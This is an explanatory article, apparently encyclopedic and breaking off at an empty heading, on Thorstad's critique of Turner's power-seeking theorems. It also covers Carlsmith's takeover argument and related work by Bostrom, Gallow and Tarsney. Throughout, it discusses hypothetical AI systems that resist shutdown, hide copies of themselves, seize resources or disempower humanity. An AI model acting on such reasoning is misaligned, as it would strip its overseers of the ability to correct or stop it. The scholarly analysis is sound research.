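# David Thorstad's critique of the power-seeking theorems

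## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve a wide range of goals. The best known come from the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that, in a simple model of decision-making, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this result offers very little support for the argument from power-seeking, which holds that AI systems with many different goals will seek power over humans and so cause an existential catastrophe. He accepts the proofs but disputes two inferences from them. The first is that a system that keeps its options open will disempower humanity. The second is that what holds for most ways of assigning rewards also holds for the systems people actually build.

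The critique began on Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, with three posts in 2023 on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Thorstad (2023), in *Blog update*, placed them in a series called "Exaggerating the risks". The second post was about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, then turned to the theorems themselves. It raised five challenges and applied them to two models, Turner's and an early one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent shifts resources between regions of a universe. In late 2024, Thorstad guessed that journal referees would cut the early model, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence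 and power-seeking*, dropped it. The new version has three challenges, all aimed at Turner's model, and a new section on an informal argument that starts from misaligned goals.

### States, rewards and visits

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner, Smith and colleagues first drafted in 2019, uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. (Thorstad discusses the version that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021.) There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives the agent a numerical reward in each state, which represents how good it is to be there.

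The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible under a given reward function.

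The running example in the paper has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can make three moves. One leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, with no way back to the start. Each room has an entry state, which the agent must leave at once, followed by a top state and a bottom state. The agent can move back and forth between these two forever. It can also stay put in either of them in the right room, but only in the bottom one in the left room.

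Suppose the agent's policy is to shut down immediately. The agent then spends the first step in the start state and every later step in the shutdown state. If each visit is discounted by a factor of γ per step, the visits total 1 for the start state, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) for the shutdown state, and 0 for the other six states. Turner and colleagues call such a list of totals a state visit distribution. The policy's value is the sum of each total multiplied by that state's reward. They write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions available from a state s. This set formally represents the agent's options and does not depend on rewards.

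### POWER

One philosophical tradition understands power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the paper's measure, POWER, follows it. Take a state s, draw a reward function R from some distribution, and let V(R, s, γ) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from s. Averaging V over the distribution gives a first measure of how well placed the agent is. It has two faults. The agent gets credit for the reward in s itself, where it already stands and over which it has no control. And because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), the measure tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The final definition corrects both:

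POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current visit. The remaining visits, once discounted, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total reward into an average per step.

In the eight-state example, if each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. The bottom state of the right-hand room has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, because the agent can stay in whichever state has the higher reward. The bottom state of the left-hand room has POWER of about 0.58 when γ is near 1, because the agent can visit the top state only every other step, even when that state has the higher reward.

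POWER is calculated as if the agent follows the best policy, even if it could never find that policy. As Turner and colleagues note in an appendix, a person picks the winning lottery ticket under some policy, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They sketch a variant that averages over the policies an agent knows about, but the main theorems use the idealized version.

### Copies, orbits and "most"

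POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards just the shutdown state, then shutdown has the greatest POWER. Early drafts of the paper avoided this by assuming that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 version instead compares the POWER of states across rearrangements of the reward distribution.

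State s offers "more options" than s′ if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), meaning that some swap of states turns every visit distribution in F(s′) into one in F(s). A swap exchanges certain pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, φ·F(s′) ⊆ F(s), where φ is the swap. The same definition works for the visit distributions that follow a particular action. In the example, going left allows four visit distributions and going right allows six. Swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns the four into four of the six. In the other two, the agent settles at the top.

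The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging its numbers among the states. With eight states and eight different numbers, an orbit has 40,320 members. "Most" then has an exact meaning:

A ≥most B when, in every orbit, at least as many members make A greater than B as make A less than B.

Turner and colleagues state this for distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case. The definition counts members of an orbit equally and does not give the probability that a real system has such a goal. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

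Thorstad prints a strict "greater than" between the two counts, as in the 2024 paper, although the gloss beside it correctly has "at least as many". The strict version fails for a reward function that gives every state the same number. That function is the only member of its orbit, and neither option is better under it, so both counts are zero.

Thorstad's critique uses two results. The first is that more options mean more POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then at every discount rate

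POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

The proof pairs off rearrangements within an orbit. If s′ has more POWER than s under one member of the orbit, applying the swap φ to that member gives a partner under which s has more POWER than s′. No two members share a partner, so s has more POWER than s′ under at least as many members as s′ has more than s.

The second result is about actions: keeping options open tends to be optimal. Write P(s, a, γ) for the probability that action a is optimal in state s, which for a single known reward function is simply 1 or 0. Suppose that the visit distributions following a contain a copy of those following a′, and that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions now. Then, again at every discount rate,

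P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

In the two-room example, this inequality holds for right over left. The majority is strict if the larger set also includes an extra option that is the unique best choice for some reward function, because the reverse inequality then fails. Settling at the top of the right-hand room is such an option.

### Shutdown

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a different result, which covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). Rewards collected along the way then drop out. All that counts is the state in which the agent finally settles, or the cycle of states that it ends up repeating. Corollary 6.14 is about states in which an agent can stay for ever. If the agent can reach at least two of them from s, then for any one of them, x,

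P(ending up somewhere other than x) ≥most P(ending up at x for good),

where P is now the probability that an outcome maximizes average reward. If it can reach a third such state, the reverse inequality fails.

The corollary restricts only where agents stay, not which states they pass through. A robot that maximizes average reward will tend not to idle forever at a particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may cross that spot many times. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's screens therefore favour survival, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

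In a smaller case, an agent can shut down, or it can go to a junction and choose among n other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. All rewards differ, and γ is close enough to 1 that the single visit to the junction does not matter. The best plan is therefore to go to the end state with the largest reward. Across all rearrangements of the rewards, each of the n + 1 end states, counting shutdown, has the largest reward equally often, so shutdown is best in 1/(n + 1) of them. For n = 2, the rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the end states in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, or one third. With n = 9 the share falls to a tenth. With n = 1 it is exactly half, which is why the corollary needs a third state before it yields a majority. An agent with γ near 0 compares only the next reward on each side, so the split is even however many end states lie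 beyond the junction.

The result depends only on the number of end states in the model, not on what those states are or who chose the rewards. Thorstad later uses this in an example where shutdown becomes a large network of harmless states.

Thorstad uses a shorter argument for the shutdown result, but it does not quite work. In both versions of the critique, he applies the theorem about actions to the two-room example and concludes that, at every discount rate, most reward functions favour either room over shutdown. The theorem does not apply here because neither room contains a copy of the shutdown path. An agent that shuts down is in its final state from the next step onward, while an agent that enters a room must first spend a step in an entry state where it cannot remain.

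The conclusion fails too. There are eight ways to give one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. Going left is better than shutdown in only one of them, when the 0 is on the shutdown state. Shutdown is better in two, when the 0 is on the left-hand entry state, which an agent going left cannot avoid, or on the bottom state, the only one in that room where the agent can stay. The other five are ties. These counts are the same at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Under average reward, the single visit to the entry state no longer matters, so each option is better in one case and the inequality holds. The matching claim about POWER also holds at every discount rate, because POWER leaves out the reward of the entry state.

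This does not weaken Thorstad's case, but it does show that the discount rate needs careful treatment. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he set Corollary 6.14 aside to spare readers the mathematics and does not contest the inference Turner draws from it. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result only for average reward, and they leave to future work the link between that case and agents whose γ is close to 1.

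### Where the theorems apply

The theorems do not cover every environment, and readers who debated the paper with Turner online pressed him on how much it omitted. Thorstad's three challenges would stand even if the theorems covered every environment.

Randomness is the biggest obstacle to applying the theorems. Suppose that one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. A player who runs into a ghost this turn still ends at one definite game-over screen. A player who survives the turn cannot be sure of reaching any particular final screen, because the screen also shows where the ghosts are. Each of the survivor's possible long-run outcomes is therefore a probability distribution over many screens, and no swap of states can match such a distribution with a certainty. The definitions allow for random transitions, but the condition for applying the theorems fails in this game. Turner and colleagues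 concede that irregular randomness can make their similarity requirement hard to meet, and they name "almost similar" sets of outcomes as a topic for later work.

The theorems compare moves that lead to separate parts of the environment, so there is nothing to compare when a cycle or reversible action lets the agent undo a move. Both choices then leave the same long-run outcomes within reach. POWER hardly changes in such cases anyway. The paper proves that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

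One objector offered a counterexample in which five states are arranged like a one-way street. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, and the last state represents shutdown. Staying in the first state preserves the most POWER. But a far-sighted agent does best by settling in the state with the highest reward, and the first state has the highest reward in only a fifth of the ways to rearrange the rewards, so moving on is optimal for most reward functions. Turner answered that the long-run outcomes of staying and moving on overlap, so the result about optimal actions does not apply to that choice. Under most reward functions, the agent still stops before the final state, as the shutdown result predicts.

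The example shows that the optimal action is not always the one that seeks POWER, and the paper itself includes such a case. In one small environment, with rewards drawn uniformly at random, the first of two actions leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

The same debate narrowed a claim about a robot in a room with a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. The objector pointed out that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner replied that the claim was about timing, and that most reward functions give the robot no reason to break the vase now, though under many of them it may break the vase eventually.

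Turner agreed that the paper should have explained more plainly when its theorems apply, and gave the missing rule for average reward. The rule has two conditions: the long-run outcomes of one action must match a subset of the outcomes of the other, and the two sets must not overlap. Turner thinks survival automatically meets the second condition, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing else. Whether the first condition holds still depends on the environment, and the random ghost makes it fail.

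## From keeping options open to disempowering humanity

Where the theorems apply, most reward functions favour staying switched on and keeping options available. The argument from power-seeking ends with a much worse outcome, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad thinks the theorems do little to show that the first leads to the second. To show this, he starts from the version of the argument that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

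### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined the following argument about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
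3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
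6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave the premises rough probabilities and put the chance that all of them are true at about 5%. He raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Thorstad says the third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. People expect some systems to seek power because power is useful for many goals. They expect safe systems to be hard to build because it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help achieve. He mentions ways to attack other premises, such as doubting that such capable systems will exist by 2070, but does not pursue them.

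### From useful to catastrophic

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave a leading statement of instrumental convergence. He called some instrumental values convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes self-preservation, resources and better technology.

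Thorstad splits this statement at the word "implying". The first part, which he calls Goal Realization, is that some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He argues that the second does not follow from the first, because agents can have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

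This gap is easy to miss in Bostrom's examples because the agent has only one goal. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to compute more decimals of pi has no scruples to weigh against the usefulness of resources. Bostrom concludes that it would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to compute more decimals by doing so. Goal Pursuit follows almost immediately from Goal Realization for such an agent, but if an agent has several goals, someone has to show that the others do not outweigh the usefulness of power.

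Goal Pursuit also leaves open how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, which is a way of pursuing money but threatens nobody. Far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they would fail. The argument from power-seeking therefore needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things such as power to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

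Carlsmith had anticipated the comparison with people. Few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because success is too unlikely, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, circumstances explain much of human restraint. Laws, social pressure and peers with roughly equal abilities hold people back, as well as their ethics. But Thorstad's example assumes that the robber would get away with it, and his values stop him. The example shows that Goal Pursuit needs its own argument, although it gives no reason to think that an AI would share those values.

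### How much the argument needs

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. A few dangerous systems could be enough to cause a disaster even if most intelligent agents would never behave that way.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is also narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only highly capable systems that already pursue objectives their designers did not intend, by making plans with an understanding of power. Carlsmith expects such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least one physically possible situation. He treats this as an empirical claim and allows for exceptions. For instance, a system that runs an electrical grid might plan to send electricity to only one of two towns without considering plans to gain control over anything else.

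The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems, so no single system has to aim at ruling the world. Each might seek only some money, some computing power or protection from being switched off, and together they might still leave people with no control. If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about what each agent would pursue, it leaves this case out.

Thorstad asks for a broader claim than Carlsmith's argument needs, but breadth still matters for the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. If only a few odd goals led to power-seeking, developers could probably avoid them. Thorstad considers the narrower claim about misaligned agents separately and objects that ordinary misalignment would not be severe enough.

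His objection about degree is harder to answer. Anyone who accepts that some systems will seek some power still has to explain why their power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had lost control.

### When seizing power pays

Carlsmith has since moved somewhat towards Thorstad's position. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and that he had done so himself in earlier work. Seeking power has to be an AI's best option overall, not just something it has some incentive to do.

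Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Let p be the plan's chance of success, A the value the AI places on the power it would gain, and I how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. Let F be the value it places on trying and failing, and N the value of the alternative. Carlsmith does not give a formula, but in a simple expected-value calculation, seizing power is the better choice when

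p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > N.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her normal life is worth 50 to her, the money and exile are worth 80, her qualms about lying and stealing subtract 20 from that, and failure is worth −100. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so she keeps her job. She would need a chance of success above about 94% for stealing to be the better choice. Without those qualms, she would still need about 83%.

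The classic argument for an AI takeover, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, removes most of these obstacles. It assumes a superintelligent system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world very easily and in many ways. The risk of failure hardly matters because p is close to 1. Scruples about particular methods matter less because the system can choose a method that doesn't violate them. The remaining condition is that A is greater than N, which requires only that the system see some extra value in having taken over. Bostrom made a similar point about a system with the goal of making 32 paperclips. It could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if doing so had no significant downside for it.

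This is a serious answer to Thorstad's demand about degree, since even an agent with modest aims might take everything if doing so took almost no effort. It is a weaker answer to the bank-robbery example. A clever system may find a method that a rule against lying or killing does not cover, but an agent that wants people to govern themselves has a low A, in Carlsmith's terms, because it objects to their disempowerment however it comes about.

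Carlsmith agrees that if takeover is not so easy, the case depends on the details of an AI's options and motives. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system could take over easily if AI capabilities rose very quickly, but he does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already be helping with security and oversight. Those systems could also seize power, together or separately, so Carlsmith still thinks that humanity is on course to depend on AI systems' restraint, successful controls, or both.

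### Premise shifting

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting, by which he means arguing for a different claim from the one the argument needs. He takes their results to support what he calls Shutdown Avoidance: an agent whose goals would, if achieved, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity is likely to resist human attempts to shut it down. This would answer someone who thinks people could simply turn off a dangerous system, but it would not show that the system was dangerous.

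Thorstad's wording understates the shutdown result. Under Turner and colleagues' conditions, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, including many that concern harmless matters. An agent could therefore come into conflict with people just because they tried to switch it off. Thorstad grants that this would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. But the theorems give no reason to think they would. An agent might instead hide a copy of itself, or make itself too useful to switch off.

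Turner and colleagues try to close the gap by conjecturing that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They present this as an extrapolation from their results and do not prove it. A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, and everyone else is part of the environment, so a conflict over resources does not follow from the theorems alone.

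Thorstad considers two defenses of the conjecture. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. Thorstad replies, following the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humanity could also close options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

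The other defence is that agents will seek POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to collect reward, whatever the reward is for. An agent could therefore seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In the 2024 version, Thorstad adds that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. That last claim holds only if the distribution of reward functions gives enough weight to those that favour shutdown. With independent random rewards, as in the two-room example, shutdown has less POWER than either room, but being well placed to achieve goals is still not the same as having power over people.

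The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of human disempowerment. AI systems might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They might incapacitate people, leaving them unable to build flourishing lives. Or they might disenfranchise people, taking away their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that many of these outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe, which casts doubt on Carlsmith's sixth premise. Thorstad goes further and argues that the theorems do not show any of these outcomes to be likely.

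### An earlier model of seizing resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2015 model deals directly with seizing resources. Its agent moves resources between regions to maximise the regions' total value. The third theorem covers regions that the agent cares about, such as the one where humans live. Let c be the largest difference that the state of such a region can make to the agent's utility. If the agent can extract resources from the region, get back at least what it spends there, and gain more than c overall by doing so, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

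Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because an agent that maximises a sum will sacrifice a smaller part of it for a larger one. An argument is needed to show that superintelligent agents are likely to face such a choice on a scale that would disempower humanity, and that they would decide it by adding up values. Philosophers have many ways to block such trades, including moral constraints and aversion to risk. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main example, each region also has a weight, and designers could give the human region a large one so that resources would flow towards people.

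### Agents with random goals

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random, and found only modest biases. As Thorstad summarises the results, convergence holds only for keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Even the bias towards keeping options open is not a drive to make them as secure as possible. Gallow does not think power-seeking is convergent.

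The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He models an agent that works through a finite tree of choices and chance events, ending in one of several outcomes. Its options at any point are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a random draw that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of utilities and almost never makes all outcomes equally good.

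In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same probability distributions and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position also lets the agent shift the probabilities in each of the other position's distributions slightly in any direction, and so improve on them, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Information and all-purpose resources fit it more loosely.

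Gallow had warned that power is trivially useful under some definitions, such as being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary but thinks they still matter, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain more power.

In practice, most choices close some options while opening others, and comparing how much power they give may then not predict what an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally will make the first choice, because it guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one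 outcome will make the second choice, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Using examples of this kind, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

The results are more useful when an agent could gain near-absolute power, and this is the strongest reply to Thorstad's point about degree. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well without it or pursuing it had very serious downsides. This fits Carlsmith's view that convergence matters most when takeover is easy. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little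 use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world of many rival powers, like today's.

Tarsney would also worry about a much narrower claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough cause for concern.

Thorstad could answer that most people do not want to rule the world, and that an AI might not either. Tarsney's model leaves out agents that dislike seeking power in itself. But Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

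Gaining power does not necessarily mean taking it from others. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone else's request, each has absolute power over the toppings in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others.

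How the agent would use its power also matters. An agent that wanted people to run their own affairs could take absolute power and then give it back, so its interest in power would not lead it to disempower them permanently. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and accepts that their values might make them reluctant to seek power or make any power they gained harmless.

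## From most reward functions to the agents people build

Even if avoiding shutdown did lead to disempowerment, the argument from power-seeking would still need a reason to think that real AI systems will avoid shutdown. Under Turner and colleagues' conditions, most rearrangements of the rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad rejects the inference from this result to the claim that the systems people build will probably avoid shutdown too. "Most" is a count of reward functions, and it doesn't account for how people choose among them.

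### Two readings of "most"

In Thorstad's example, an agent in the two-room environment values shutdown at 3, the top and bottom states of the left-hand room at 2, those of the right-hand room at 1, and the start and the two entry states at 0. Listed in Thorstad's order, these values are (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). This agent shuts down whatever its discount rate. Swapping the 3 with a 1 from the right-hand room gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and a far-sighted agent with those values goes right. Swapping the 3 with a 2 from the left-hand room gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and a far-sighted agent with those values goes left.

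There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these eight numbers. For an agent that maximises its average reward, shutdown is the best option in 321 of them and ties for best in 149, while a room is better in the other 1,210. But the agent with the original values still shuts down, because it maximises those values and not rearrangements of them.

The same goes for an agent that is unsure what its rewards are. As Thorstad pointed out in 2024, such an agent weighs the possibilities by how likely it thinks they are. Those weights already account for any rearrangement of the rewards that it takes seriously, and the other rearrangements give it no further reason to act. The fact that most rearrangements favor power-seeking therefore doesn't help predict how a particular agent will behave.

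"Most" could instead refer to most of the agents that people might easily have built. The shutdown-seeking agent would then be a lucky accident, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given it other values, most of which favour staying on. Developers who train many such agents should therefore expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the worry. But whether the worry is justified depends on how designers choose rewards and how agents learn values, and Turner's model includes neither.

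In 2024, Thorstad called this problem designer neutrality. People want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, not what would happen if designers used no judgment. At most, the theorems show that designers should use judgment. The 2026 version argues similarly that facts about rearrangements reveal little about how an agent will behave, or about how lucky it is to behave that way. It calls this "motivational inertness".

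Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power where their conditions hold. But people do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that this could be true but wants an argument for it.

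In the blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* (2021), Turner told a reader that the results were not about which reward functions people were likely to specify. Yet Turner concludes in the same post that the results help to explain why it seems so hard to specify useful real-world objectives that give an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown. That explanation relies on the step Thorstad disputes, from a count of reward functions to a claim about the ones people are likely to specify.

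### Weighting the rearrangements

The count of rearrangements leaves out how likely training is to produce each one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) simplifies Pac-Man to three end states: a cherry, an apple and death by a ghost. Death, which stands for shutdown, is best in two of the six rearrangements, as in the earlier case with three end states. If training put 90% of its probability on those two, the agent would choose death 90% of the time. The theorem would still hold, because the other four rearrangements would still favour survival.

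More generally, suppose there is one shutdown state and n other end states, and all the rewards differ. Let w be how many times likelier, on average, training is to produce a rearrangement that favours shutdown than one that does not. Then

odds of shutdown = w/n.

For a 90% chance of shutdown, the odds must be 9 to 1, so w must be 18 with two other end states and 8,991 with 999 others.

The count therefore matters if w stays fixed as the environment grows, and any attempt to turn Turner's stronger results into a forecast assumes that it does. If the outcomes open to a surviving agent contain n separate copies of the outcomes of dying, survival is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit. In Turner's example, 2 end states follow death and 51 follow survival. The 51 states contain 25 separate pairs, so the theorem gives a bound of 25/26. Turner conjectured that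 the true bound was 51/53.

But w need not stay fixed, because developers can aim at a particular goal. One participant in an online debate about the theorems described a game of up to T steps, where an agent can quit or continue at each step. Each possible reward function rewards quitting at exactly one step. If T is a million, the agent does better by continuing at the first step under 999,999 of the million reward functions. Yet a developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. Real goals are much harder to specify, but that difficulty must come from the goals themselves rather than from the number of other reward functions.

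An earlier critic suggested weighting each reward function by how likely people are to meet an AI that pursues it, with simpler functions getting more weight. Turner replied that POWER and the probability that an action is optimal can both include such weights. That is true, but the majority result then holds for most rearrangements of the weighting, which leaves open whether the right weighting is one of them.

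### Helping an old lady

Thorstad uses a moral choice to explain why the number of bad options may matter little. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice, so robbery is best in half of the possible arrangements. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements. With 99 crimes, the share would be 99%.

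Having more crimes to choose from doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. He imagines someone objecting that different parents, genes and upbringing could easily have made him see robbery as mildly good and helping as terrible. He replies that perhaps some people have had such values, but that it is not just luck that he doesn't. In the formula, each extra crime raises n, but it also raises w, because whatever steers him away from robbery also steers him away from blackmail and murder.

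The 2024 version used a similar example to support a challenge that Thorstad called amorality. Suppose that the alternatives to shutdown are states in which an AI has permanently disempowered humanity, and the AI knows this. An agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation would not be drawn to them just because there were many. Thorstad separates understanding from motivation, since a system could know that something was wrong and not care. He accepts that AI systems may fall short in both, as people do, but the argument from power-seeking works only if they fall short badly enough to disempower humanity.

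The example works because people know a good deal about how humans acquire their values. It shows that counting is a poor guide when such knowledge is available, but not that training will give an AI decent values.

It also fits only some of the cases that the theorems cover, since most alternatives to shutdown are nothing like robbery. A robot that fetches coffee has to stay on to do its job, and its designers want it to prefer fetching coffee to shutting down. Its incentive to stay on comes from the goal they chose, not from an unlucky rearrangement of that goal. A defender of the theorems could expect many well-designed systems to have some incentive to avoid shutdown without relying on the count of reward functions. The defender would still have to show that this incentive leads to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

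### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would be durable, by which he means hard to fix. A threat with a simple technical fix gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. His proposed fix replaces the single shutdown state in the two-room environment with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two dream states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

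The theorem about optimal actions now favours Dreamland over either room at every discount rate, provided Dreamland contains a copy of the paths in that room. Three dream states are enough, one standing in for the room's entry state and the other two for its top and bottom states.

For the theorem to apply, the agent must also be able to stay in a dream state. It can stay at the top of the right-hand room for ever, and no dream path would match that one if the agent had to keep moving in Dreamland. Thorstad's definition mentions only moves between different dream states. However, he calls both Dreamland and the right-hand room "fully connected", which suggests that the agent can stay put in Dreamland too.

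Dreamland can beat each room separately without beating both together. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others, and an agent maximises its average reward. With three dream states, three rearrangements of the function favour Dreamland and four favour a room, because the rooms have four states between them that the agent can keep visiting. With four dream states the count is even, and with five Dreamland is ahead.

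The general pattern is simpler if the agent can stay in every state where it might end up. With k dream states, n other end states and rewards that all differ, the highest reward is in Dreamland in

k/(k + n)

of the rearrangements. If n is 3, a single shutdown state wins in a quarter of them, while a Dreamland of 97 states wins in 97%.

Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the inference with a dilemma. The defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If an agent would treat a huge Dreamland much like one shutdown state, we can infer little about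 what it will do from a model having only one shutdown state.

Counting sheep makes no paperclips, so it may seem obvious that Dreamland would not work on an agent that wanted only paperclips. Anyone who gives this reason is predicting the agent's behaviour from what it values, and is no longer counting rearrangements.

### How many states there are

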